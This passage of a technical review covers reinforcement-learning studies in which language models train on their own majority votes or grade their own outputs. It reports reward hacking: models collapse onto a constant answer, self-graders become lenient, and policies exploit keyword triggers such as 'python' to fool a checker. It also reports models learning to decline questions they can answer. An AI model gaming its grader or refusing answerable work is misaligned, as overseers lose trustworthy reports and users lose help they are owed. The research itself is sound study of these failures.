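He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent the collapse. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on DAPO with five rewards computed from the model's own outputs, including the majority vote. For each reward they varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the drift penalty and the number of rollouts. Nearly every run improved and then declined, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

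The policy collapsed earlier with more rollouts per question, although larger groups help a stuck policy when the labels are correct. A majority-vote reward gives no credit to a rare correct answer, and a larger group identifies the policy's most common answer more reliably.

The usual drift penalty is also far too weak. Once a constant answer wins every vote, it counts as correct on all prompts, so s = 1 in the earlier formula for the balance between reward and penalty, and the answer's log-odds settle 1/β above their starting value. If the penalty applied to the final answer alone, β would have to be at least 0.18 to keep an answer that starts at 3% from rising above 90%. Shafayat and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues used 0.001, and Ye and colleagues used 0.005.

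He and colleagues prove a related result for a single question. If an update reached the best policy under the current vote and penalty, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Real updates don't get that far, but repeating them still drives the answer's probability toward 1. To test this, they trained a model on one problem at a time, using 1,024 rollouts per step. On four randomly chosen problems, the most common answer's share of the rollouts rose from 7%–15% at the start to 98.5%–99.8% after 50 steps.

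The proof assumes that the majority answer to a question never changes, so it explains how the policy settles on one answer per question, but not how it settles on the same answer for every question. That requires the answer 1 to overtake the original majority answer on most questions.

The low starting shares suggest how this could happen. Suppose the policy answers 1 in 15% of its rollouts on every question. On an easy question, where 70% of the rollouts give the correct answer, 1 almost never wins the vote. On a hard question where no other answer gets more than 10%, 1 usually wins if the group is large. Training on hard questions would then raise the probability of 1 on all questions, so 1 would start to win on somewhat easier ones too. This would also explain why the collapse is sudden, since each additional question where 1 wins would raise its probability further.

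Models differ greatly in how soon they collapse. He and colleagues define the *collapse step* as the point where reward accuracy falls below 1%. At that point the rollouts for nearly every question agree on a wrong answer, though the measure does not show whether that answer is the same across questions. Among seven models, the collapse step ranged from 34 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 to 383 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Models that collapsed later also tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct labels.

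Further training before reinforcement learning can help a weak model benefit from it. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, majority-vote training did not improve the instruction-tuned version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They then trained the base version on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning for 43,500 problems. After that, majority-vote training raised its accuracy on held-out problems. It did not do so when the model was fine-tuned on the same problems without the reasoning.

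Using a larger model does not by itself prevent the decline. Ye and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model for ten passes through MATH. With the majority vote, its accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%. With the block on the answer tokens, its accuracy peaked at 80.6% and ended at 80.3%. None of the four teams reported majority-vote training on a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so it is unknown how long today's largest models could train this way before their accuracy fell.

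### Why small training sets stayed stable

He and colleagues also varied the number of training questions from 32 to 16,384. Every run had 600 steps of 32 questions each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 questions using three random seeds, the runs with 32 questions never collapsed and those with 512 always did.

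Repetition was not the cause. The model saw each question 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest. He et al. suggest that a small set lets the model memorize an answer to each question without changing its general behavior. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 questions had drifted about twice as far from its starting version as the one trained on 32.

Shafayat and colleagues have a complementary explanation, based on training with just the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model soon settled on one answer per problem, and its accuracy stayed high. Once the rollouts for every problem were unanimous, the advantages were all zero and stopped changing the model. A large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the rollouts disagree, and each of them reinforces whatever answer is most common. This is probably why models trained on large datasets end up giving the same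 answer to every question, instead of settling on one answer per question as they do with small datasets.

The memorized answers need not be correct. He and colleagues picked 32 questions on which nearly all the initial majority votes were wrong, and training on them still improved accuracy on AIME 2024, so the gain cannot have come from learning those answers. They think training made the model give its most common answer more often in general, which helps on new questions where that answer is right.

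The limit of 128 questions does not always hold. Shafayat and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on 919 AIME problems for ten passes, or about 570 steps, and it did as well as when trained with correct answers. Their model was larger and specialized in mathematics, and the problems were different, so the safe number of questions probably depends on both the model and the problems.

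### Balanced labels, easier questions and fixed votes

Balancing the correct answers does not reduce the reward for a constant answer, because the reward does not depend on the correct answers. For example, in the run by Ye and colleagues, the answer 1 was correct for only 2.4% of the problems, so a policy that always answered 1 would have received almost no reward if the reward had been based on correct labels.

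Even the restoring force that balancing normally creates can reverse. Suppose exactly half of the prompts have the answer "yes", and the policy says "yes" with probability 0.9 on those and 0.6 on the "no" prompts. Using the slope from the earlier calculation, the pull toward "yes" in large groups is

- with correct labels: 0.5 × 0.09 − 0.5 × 0.24 = −0.075
- with the majority vote: 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.24 = +0.165

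Correct labels push the policy back toward "no". When the majority vote sets the reward, "yes" also wins on the "no" prompts, so both halves of the data push toward "yes". If the policy said "yes" on only 40% of the rollouts for "no" prompts, the vote would be correct on both halves and the pull would be −0.075 again. Balancing therefore helps only as long as the majority answer is correct for each class. Balancing also requires the correct answers, and a team that has them can use them as the reward.

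Selecting questions by difficulty can delay the collapse, depending on which questions remain. Rahman and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question before training, removed every question that the model always or never got right, and drew evenly from the remaining difficulty levels. The 3-billion-parameter model still ended up answering 0. This filter removes questions that give no signal when the labels are correct, but it keeps questions that the model rarely gets right. If the model gets a question right once in 16 tries, a majority-vote reward usually trains it toward a wrong answer.

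Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, ranking questions either by how often the starting model was right or by how often its rollouts agreed, which needs no labels. With either ranking, the model did not collapse in three passes through the data, about 1,090 steps at their usual batch size, and it did about as well as a model trained on all of DAPO with correct answers. The selection also worked for a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. The rollouts soon agreed about 90% of the time on these easy questions, so further training changed the model little. Shafayat and colleagues caution that the model could still collapse with longer training.

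They also tested stopping early, using 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, that they had set aside. They stopped training when accuracy on these problems peaked. Accuracy on all the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labeled sample was enough to preserve the gains.

Co-Reward, a method from 2025, changes the vote by having the model also answer a paraphrase of each question. As Ye and colleagues describe it, the majority answer to the paraphrase sets the reward for the original question, and vice versa. Answers that depend on a quirk of the wording lose their reward, but a constant answer still earns the maximum because it doesn't depend on the wording. In their tests, Co-Reward raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score from 32.6% to 34.7% but made little difference on two larger models. It also broke down in the ten-pass run, though the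 model's answers became more random instead of converging on one.

Only one of the measures that Shafayat and colleagues tested keeps a constant answer from earning a high reward. Before training, they had the starting model vote once on every question and used its majority answers as fixed labels. The policy could not change these labels by changing its answers, so always answering 1 would earn reward only on questions where the starting model had voted for 1. Training was much more stable than with continuously updated votes and reached about the same accuracy.

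The policy still needs to produce new rollouts during training. In an extreme test, He and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 questions, fixed the votes, and updated the policy 1,024 times on those rollouts. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on three mathematics contests fell to zero.

Class imbalance matters again when the votes are fixed. If the starting model voted "no" on 75% of a set of yes-or-no questions, always answering "no" would earn an average reward of 0.75, the same as with correct labels in those proportions. A team could balance the questions by these votes without knowing the correct answers. That would remove the advantage of always answering "no", but the policy would still learn the starting model's mistakes.

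## Experiments in which the model judges its own work

Majority voting needs short final answers that a program can compare. An essay or an email has no such answer, so some teams have the model judge whether its own responses meet the requirements, using the same weights for writing and judging. The constant answer here is a verdict, such as "yes" to every response.

### Why leniency pays

Suppose a model's responses meet 70% of the requirements in its prompts. As a grader, the model says "yes" to 90% of the requirements that a response meets and to 30% of those that it fails. If the reward is the share of "yes" verdicts, it averages

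0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

Improving the responses so that they meet 80% of the requirements would raise the reward to 0.78. Perfect responses would raise it to only 0.90, because the grader wrongly rejects a tenth of what it should accept. With the responses unchanged, raising the log-odds of "yes" by 2 on all verdicts gives a reward of 0.92, and always saying "yes" gives 1.0.

In these experiments, answering "yes" more often increases reward on both good and bad responses, so no mix of the two removes the incentive to be lenient. With correct labels, it would increase reward on good responses but reduce it on bad ones.

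A model that grades its own responses can raise its expected reward by writing responses that score higher or by giving the same responses higher scores. Standard GRPO optimizes only for the first, because it treats each reward as a fixed number. The grader can still become more lenient if the team also trains the verdicts to increase the reward, or if training the model's writing also changes its verdicts.

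In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) found that training an image generator damaged its judge when the two shared weights, even though no gradient flowed from the reward into the judge. The reward was how strongly the model favored "yes" when asked whether an image matched its prompt. They tested how well the judge ranked pairs of good and bad images set aside before training, where 0.5 means chance and 1 means a perfect ranking. The judge's score fell from 0.812 to 0.630 when it shared trainable weights with the generator, and stayed at 0.812 when it was a frozen copy.

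### Always-yes collapse

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), mostly from the company Cohere, studied the problem in text. They trained the language model Command R7B on prompts with explicit requirements. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, had turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. In one example, a response must mention Paris, consist of exactly three bullet points and avoid the word "travel". A response that meets only two of these requirements gets a basic checklist reward of 2/3. The self-grading version of the reward is 1 if the response meets every requirement, and otherwise gives scaled-down partial credit.

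The team measured progress on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. The checklist reward did not use the program's results, so those results show whether the model actually got better at following instructions.

When the model graded itself without any safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, while the measured reward improved. Dash and colleagues call this *always-yes collapse* and give two causes:

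- The writer and the grader have the same biases, which the paper calls "correlated priors". The responses that the model writes most easily are also those whose quality it is most likely to overrate. A grader that looks accurate on a fixed test set may therefore be much less accurate on the model's own responses.
- One update changes both roles, which the paper calls "gradient coupling". The measured reward rises whether the responses improve or the grader becomes more permissive, and nothing in the reward favors the first.

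The second cause matches the calculation above, but the evidence for it is indirect. The team describes the fall in IFEval as "consistent with" always-yes collapse but does not report how the share of "yes" verdicts changed. A complete collapse would also not explain the fall by itself, because if every verdict were "yes", every group would be uniform and the model would stop changing. For the score to fall 19 points, the verdicts must still differ and favor worse responses.

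GRPO's division by the standard deviation may have contributed, because it gives a rare low score a large negative advantage even when that score is only slightly below the others. As a grader becomes more lenient, a few stray "no" verdicts can determine most of the update. The team also trained without a drift penalty.

### Putting "no" verdicts back into the data

Dash and colleagues first reduced the noise by sampling three or eight verdicts per checklist item. They then added three stabilizers.

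The first is a set of labeled examples, each with a prompt, a response, one checklist item and the known verdict. The model earns a reward for giving that verdict, so always answering "yes" fails on every example labeled "no".

The second is a set of replayed examples from the current model's own responses. An item enters the set with the label "yes" if at least 75% of its sampled verdicts are "yes", and with the label "no" if at most 37.5% are. The team discards the items in between. With three votes, a "yes" label therefore requires three "yes" votes, while a "no" label requires only two "no" votes.

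The third is a penalty on "yes" verdicts for responses that missed at least one item. It applies to every item that received at least one "yes" vote, including items the response met. If a text about Paris has exactly three bullet points but contains the forbidden word "travel", the penalty also discourages the correct "yes" for the bullet points. Too strong a penalty could therefore make the grader reject good work.

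The team tested four combinations for 100 steps each:

| Training | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.89% |
| Labeled examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
| The same with penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Replayed examples added, three votes | 76.27% |
| Replayed examples added, eight votes | 77.02% |

All four runs improved on the starting model, but each combination differs from the next by only about four of the 541 prompts. All four also used labeled examples and the penalty, so the comparison does not show whether either would be enough alone. It also does not show that the stabilizers prevent collapse for long, because the run without them lasted four times as many training steps.

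Labeled examples come closest to balancing the data, because they restore "no" cases regardless of the grader's current judgments. Replayed examples do so only while the grader still rejects some items. The penalty adds no cases and directly counters the general drift toward "yes". If the grader approved everything, every replayed example would be labeled "yes", and the penalty would have no effect because no response would count as a failure. Only the labeled examples would still include "no" cases, and GRPO could learn from them only if the model occasionally output "no".

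The labeled set can itself be unbalanced, and the paper does not give its shares of "yes" and "no".

### When the model changes the class shares

Labeling every response correctly does not control the share of each class either, because the model writes the responses it judges. *$V_1$* (2026) describes this problem in training a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and score them in pairs. Tests determine which programs are correct, so the grader cannot raise its reward by being lenient, as with the verifiers trained on known labels. But if training includes pairs in which both programs are wrong, the model may start writing empty programs. These are easy to reject, so a grader that gives every program a low score earns a high reward. The remedy is to train the grader only on pairs with at least one correct program.

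In the second failure in *$V_1$*, the grader learned to give every program a score of 0.5, on a scale where correct programs should get 1 and wrong ones 0. The fix was to give no reward for scores more than 0.2 away from the right value. If the reward had been 1 minus the distance from the right value, a constant 0.5 would have been a safe choice that always earned 0.5, but choosing the likelier of 0 and 1 would have earned more on average, except on programs equally likely to be right or wrong.

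### Labels from agreement

*CoVerRL* (March 2026) trains a grader without known labels by using agreement among the model's answers. The model writes 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, and the most common answer is provisionally treated as correct. The model then judges up to eight solutions with that answer and is rewarded for the verdict "correct". It judges a solution with the least common answer equally often and is rewarded for the verdict "incorrect". A problem stays in the batch only if a majority of the verdicts on the most common answer are "correct".

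Because the two sets are equal in size, a grader that always gives the same verdict earns only 0.5. *CoVerRL* gives another reason for balancing them. Solutions with the agreed answer tend to resemble one another, while wrong solutions vary widely, so a grader trained on unbalanced sets might learn the features of wrong solutions and lose the ability to recognize correct ones.

The paper also argues that balancing turns the training into implicit preference learning. Let p₊ be the probability of the verdict "correct" on a solution with the agreed answer, and p₋ the same probability on a solution with the rare answer. The standard deviations of the rewards are then σ₊ = √(p₊(1 − p₊)) and σ₋ = √(p₋(1 − p₋)). For equally large sets, GRPO's update is proportional to

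σ₊ × (gradient of the log-odds of "correct" on the agreed solution) − σ₋ × (gradient of the log-odds of "correct" on the rare solution)

If the grader is equally good at accepting agreed solutions and rejecting rare ones, σ₊ equals σ₋. Anything that makes the verdict "correct" more likely on both solutions alike then cancels, leaving only what distinguishes them. This resembles direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another. Here, the verdict "correct" is the preferred outcome on the agreed solution and the rejected outcome on the rare one.

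*CoVerRL* derives this with log-probabilities and an approximation that is accurate only near 50%, but the cancellation is exact with log-odds. The method is not strictly equivalent to DPO, because DPO compares two responses to one prompt, while these verdicts concern two different solutions. The useful part is the cancellation, which is the same result as for the shared shift on balanced labels. If there were three times as many "incorrect" cases as "correct" ones, the second term would be three times as large and would push the grader toward "incorrect" on everything.

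In an experiment with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the comparison run used an existing method for checking and revising solutions, with majority-vote labels and without equal sampling. The grader came to reject practically every solution, right or wrong. Accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero, and the model's first attempts then broke down too. The balanced method remained stable.

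However, the comparison run also used PPO, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and scaled its advantages differently. *CoVerRL* reports several runs that each remove one component of the method, but none removes only the balancing. The result is consistent with the argument but does not show that balancing alone made the difference.

### When the agreed answer is wrong

Equal sampling fixes how many labels of each kind the grader sees, whether or not the labels are true. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 8:

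| Answers in 32 solutions | Labeled "correct" | Labeled "incorrect" | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 say 8, nine say 10, three say 6 | 8 | 6 | Both |
| 20 say 10, nine say 8, three say 6 | 10 | 6 | Only "incorrect" |
| 20 say 10, nine say 6, three say 8 | 10 | 8 | Neither |

The preference argument is reversed in the last row, where training teaches the grader to prefer the wrong solution to the right one. A grader that only recognizes the model's usual answers would earn the full reward in all three rows.

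A model can still learn something about correctness from such labels if most agreed answers are right. In a run with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the grader filtered out about 22% of the wrong agreed answers at the start and nearly 50% at the end, while discarding about 5% of the right ones. If 70% of the agreed answers are right before filtering, this filtering would raise that share to 74% at the start and 82% at the end. The reported share rose from 75% to 88%, so the agreed answers probably also became more accurate before filtering.

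The limits are clearer on harder tests. The next table compares the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on its own solutions with the accuracy it would get by always giving the same verdict. MATH500, AMC and AIME 2024 contain mathematics problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

| Test | Before: always "correct" | Before: model's verdicts | After: better constant verdict | After: model's verdicts |
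|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.1% | 54.0% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| AMC | 25.5% | 30.9% | 52.4% | 70.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.2% | 12.9% | 85.4% | 58.8% |
| GPQA | 29.9% | 35.7% | 63.8% | 58.4% |

The grader approved nearly everything before training, so its verdicts were only slightly more accurate than always saying "correct". Training widened this margin, but on AIME 2024 and GPQA the verdicts were still less accurate than always saying "incorrect". The grader may nevertheless have learned something about these questions. If it accepted 95% of the right AIME solutions, it must have rejected about 53% of the wrong ones. That was too lenient to match always saying "incorrect", because 85% of the AIME solutions were wrong.

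### A separate, fixed grader

A frozen grader cannot become more lenient during training, but it keeps whatever leniency it had at the start. When Dash and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model as the grader, the IFEval score was 73.83% after 200 steps, practically unchanged. *CoVerRL* also tested an untrained grader. It approved nearly everything and so added little to majority voting. Accuracy on MATH500 was 64.6%, about the same as the 65.1% with majority voting alone.

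Stronger graders helped much more. With GPT-OSS-20B as a separate grader, IFEval rose to 82.4% after 200 steps and 84.2% after 500. This grader was far from perfect, since it approved about 28% of the requirements that responses failed and rejected about 13% of those they met. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain why training can tolerate such errors when they are random. The learning signal shrinks in proportion to

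J = share of right responses accepted − share of wrong responses accepted

For GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts on single items, J is 0.87 − 0.28 = 0.59. A grader that always answers "yes" has J = 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always answers "no" has J = 0 − 0 = 0. J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

The formula no longer applies when the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in a program that checked sums of decimal numbers. They trained two models for 500 steps and then tested them on new sums with a correct checker:

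| Planted error | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

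Wrong rejections mostly slowed learning, because the policy could avoid whatever triggered them. When the checker rejected all correct answers in English, for example, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. Wrong acceptances were more harmful. In the runs where the checker accepted nearly right answers, almost every response earned the reward after about 50 steps, so the policy had little left to learn from and its accuracy leveled off.

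The two keywords had different effects because the model used them in different kinds of responses. Responses that began with "Certainly" still contained mostly correct arithmetic. To include "python", the model wrote imitation program code followed by an arbitrary number. Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation with 51 three-word phrases, measuring how common each phrase was initially and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average. Rewarding common phrases from worse responses led to collapse, while rewarding phrases from better responses led to a plateau. Rare phrases from worse responses tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them.

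The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm training. When the checker accepted nearly right answers on only one side of the correct value, it made fewer errors at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but training ended worse, probably because the policy learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

A fixed grader that approves everything would therefore stop training, while one that selectively approves bad responses can ruin the model. This suggests that always-yes verdicts alone did not cause the fall in the Cohere experiment. Language-model judges can also have exploitable errors that nobody planted. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training against such a judge ended in content-free replies, and that adding examples labeled "no" to judges' training data made the judges more robust.

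Chen and Pan found both problems in their image generators. On GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, scores fell by 9.4 points with a shared judge and by 7.6 points with a frozen one, so freezing the judge prevented only a small part of the loss. Retraining the judge on its own verdicts between rounds did not solve the problem either. Its agreement with outside judges recovered briefly after each retraining, but the peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

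Occasional correct verdicts can help, but how many are needed depends on the error. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty checker with a correct one. Using the correct checker every tenth step was enough for the policy to learn more slowly instead of reaching a plateau. To prevent the collapse with "python", they had to use it every second step, and in most of the alternating runs the policy still produced the trigger alongside correct reasoning. Chen and Pan locked the judge after a short warm-up and needed fewer outside judgments because they sent outside models mainly the images whose scores had drifted most. With outside scores for one image in 16, the generator did better than when a comparable outside judge scored every image.

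## Experiments in which declining to answer becomes the constant answer

Developers who want a model to stop making up answers often let it decline to answer. A common reward gives +1 for a right answer, −c for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". Unlike "True" or "False", declining is never scored as wrong, so a policy that declines every question earns 0 whatever the correct answers are. Balancing the correct answers can't change that reward. The relevant imbalance is between questions the model can answer and questions it can't.

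### When answering pays

If the model would be right with probability a, answering earns on average

a − c(1 − a) = (1 + c)·a − c

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses c, and declining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is a, answering earns a − c(1 − a) on average. This is above 0 only if a exceeds c/(1 + c), a threshold known as Chow's rule. With c = 1, the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. With c = 3, its chance of being right must be above 75%. At a 60% chance, answering earns 0.2 on average with c = 1 and loses 0.6 with c = 3.

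Suppose a model is right 25% of the time on hard questions and 95% of the time on easy ones, and 80% of the training questions are hard. If the share of easy questions were above the value in the last column of the table, answering everything would earn more reward than declining everything.

| Penalty c | Answering pays above | Reward for answering a hard question | Reward for answering an easy question | Reward for answering everything | Easy questions needed |
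|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.50 | +0.90 | −0.22 | 36% |
| 3 | 75% | −2.00 | +0.80 | −1.44 | 71% |
| 4.5 | 82% | −3.13 | +0.73 | −2.36 | 81% |

Equal numbers of hard and easy questions would therefore be enough with c = 1 but not with c = 3.

With c = 3, the best policy answers only the easy questions and earns 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16. If a policy starts by answering everything and ends by declining everything, its reward rises from −1.44 to 0. That is 90% of the possible improvement, so its reward curve looks like that of a successful training run.

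### How declining spreads to easy questions

The earlier slope calculation for "False" also applies to declining. Suppose the policy answers every question with probability 0.9, and c = 3. Raising the log-odds of answering equally on all questions changes the reward at a rate of 0.09 × (−1.44) = −0.13, so training pushes the policy to decline both easy and hard questions more often. Learning to answer easy questions more often and hard ones less often has an only slightly steeper slope, 0.09 × (0.8 × 2.00 + 0.2 × 0.80) = 0.16, and declining all questions more often is again easier to learn.

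The pull toward declining reverses if the policy learns to tell easy questions from hard ones before it stops answering. For example, once it answers 20% of the easy questions and 1% of the hard ones, the shared shift has a slope of about +0.01, which moves the policy back toward answering.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this on trivia questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model was initially right in 15–35% of its tries on 80% of the training questions, and in at least 90% of its tries on the other 20%. The penalty was 4.5. The first token of each response had to be a marker for either answering or declining, so the team could read the probability of answering directly from the model. Their algorithm did not divide by the standard deviation.

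The researchers tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. In all three seeds, the median probability of answering fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01 within ten steps, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model could still answer the questions correctly. When forced to answer each one 256 times, it was right 94–97% of the time on average.

Each run had a control that used the same questions and random numbers. In the control, the hard questions produced no reward signal, but the drift penalty still applied to them. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at practically 1 in all three controls, so the rewards on the hard questions caused the collapse.

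This control is the closest the study comes to changing the mix of prompts. It suggests that removing the hard questions would have kept the model answering, but training only on easy questions gives a model no incentive to learn to decline. Che and colleagues did not train on intermediate mixes, so the shares in the table's last column are untested. They also varied the penalty in a simulation with an average accuracy of 55%. The policy collapsed with c = 4.5 but not with c = 1, as Chow's rule predicts for that average.

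A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed into declining to answer within ten steps, and the median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median then recovered to nearly 1, though the mean reached only 0.65. The collapse can therefore end by itself, but a team that stopped training after 5,000 steps would have missed the recovery.

### Why the drift penalty does not restore answering

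Let p be the probability of answering a question. The expected reward changes with the log-odds of answering at the rate p(1 − p) × ((1 + c)a − c). The drift penalty pulls the log-odds back at the rate β × p(1 − p) × (the distance they have moved). Both rates contain the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.001 at p = 0.001, so the penalty and the reward signal weaken together as p approaches 0. Che and colleagues measured the gradient on the decision to answer at the end of the collapsed runs. The reward contributed 0 and the penalty less than 0.000000001. In the control, the reward contributed 108.

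The two forces balance only after the policy has moved very far. In the example with c = 3, the log-odds of answering settle 1.44/β below their starting value. With β = 0.1, a policy that began by answering 90% of questions would end up answering about five in a million. For it to still answer 10% of them, β would have to be about 0.33.

A drift penalty that measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the trained one, grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero. In the same example, β = 0.01 would keep the policy answering about 0.6% of questions. Che and colleagues derived this kind of lower limit mathematically but did not train a language model with it.

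GRPO's division by the standard deviation also cancels the effect of the penalty's size once answers are rare. Suppose seven of eight rollouts decline and one answers. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty c is 1, 3 or 4.5. The policy then learns to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, even if the developers wanted it to answer only when it was at least 82% sure.

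Discarding groups in which every rollout declines does not help either. It makes each update larger, but the gradient from the remaining groups still points in the same direction. Che and colleagues prove that the expected reward gradient per sampled rollout does not change.

Their repair removes declining from training. The model answers every question, and a small added component reads the model's internal state and reports a probability r that the answer will be right. The reward is

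2 × (1 if right, otherwise 0) + 1 − (outcome − r)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In use, the system declines when r is below the threshold. The first term is necessary because the second can reward deliberate failure. A model with a 30% chance of being right that reports 0.3 earns 0.79 from the second term on average, whereas a model that is always wrong and reports 0 earns 1.

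With this reward, the share of easy questions the smaller model would answer rose from 47% to 78–81%, and accuracy rose too. The larger model reached 98% in a single run. The training questions were the same as in the collapsed runs, so the fix did not depend on a better mix of questions. But it requires an added component, and the team did not test confidence that the model states in words.

### Always answering or always declining

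In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) kept the questions fixed and changed the penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school math problems, and 70.1% of its answers were initially correct. Chow's threshold equals 70.1% at a penalty of c = 2.34, so they chose penalties above and below that value.

| Penalty c | Answering pays above | Problems declined after 100 steps |
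|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (two runs) | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 (two runs) | 90% | At least 99% |

The model ended up answering nearly everything or declining nearly everything. With the smaller penalties, it still answered most problems where its chance of success was below the threshold. With the largest penalty, it declined even the problems it had solved in all eight tries before training. Whether it answered a problem depended more on its average accuracy than on its chance of solving that problem.

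The run with c = 2.9 should have collapsed into always declining, because 70.1% is below 75%. But the model's accuracy when it answered rose past 75% within 40 steps. This was probably real improvement, since accuracy also rose from 71% to 79% in a run with c = 0.6, where the model answered almost every question. With c = 9.4, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, well short of 90%.

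### A sure reward for "correct"

In most of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, the constant answer is an unchecked verdict of "correct" rather than declining to answer. The model reads a computer program and says whether it is correct or buggy. "Correct" always earns b. "Buggy" earns r if the model also gives an input on which the program fails, and otherwise 0. If the model finds such an input for a buggy program with probability p, answering "buggy" earns more on average only when p·r/b is above 1. The same rule applies when declining earns 0, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −c, because adding c to every reward gives b = c and r = 1 + c.

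They tested the threshold in seven conditions: two code models, four versions of a logic task, and the math problems above. They counted a run as collapsed if, at the end, the model gave the honest verdict (or, on the math problems, an answer) at most 20% of the time. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Most runs below 1 did, though several at 0.93 to 0.95 did not. The threshold is less precise for code, where both models collapsed at 0.95 and avoided collapse at 2, but were still recovering at 1.25 when training ended. Most of these results come from one seed.

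In the runs that survived below the threshold of 1, the model became better at finding valid proofs before it stopped trying. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the runs with a checker survived. Before three further logic runs finished, they also recorded a forecast that each had a 4–13% chance of recovering, and none recovered.

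The code data already contained equal numbers of correct and buggy programs. This balance did not prevent the collapse because "correct" earned b on both halves. The next table shows the final results for a 3-billion-parameter code model, with one run per setting.

| Training | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66% | 80% | 73% |
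| Both kinds, ratio 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both kinds, ratio 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 68% |
| Both kinds, ratio 2 | 74% | 79% | 76.5% |
| Both kinds, ratio 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% |
| Only buggy programs, ratio 1.25 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The last row shows a direct test of changing the mix. With both kinds of program at a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy fell from 66% to 26% by step 10 and was at most 1% from step 20 to step 60. This happened because learning to say "correct" on correct programs carried over to buggy ones. Removing the correct programs ended this problem, but within 30 steps the model had switched to the opposite constant answer, calling every program buggy.

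Changing the reward worked better. A ratio of 2 produced the only model with a higher balanced accuracy than before training, but a ratio of 3 made the model call too many correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov also found that training can start with a generous reward and switch to a stricter one later. On the harder logic task, they started three runs with a reward only for valid proof, then lowered the ratio to 0.92, a value calculated using the original model's success rate. After the change, these runs gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time. Three runs trained at 0.92 from the start fell to 4–15% honest verdicts and ended at 20–47%.

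### Giving up one kind of question

A model can also stop answering one category of questions while its overall rate of declining looks normal. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on trivia. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", which gives the same threshold as c = 1. In many of their 814 runs, another language model judged the answers without seeing the correct ones.

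At its usual setting, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that the trained model never learned to decline. Yue and Vance therefore made the judge strict enough to accept only about 35% of the untrained model's answers. One strict judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, despite giving that answer a 96% chance of being correct.

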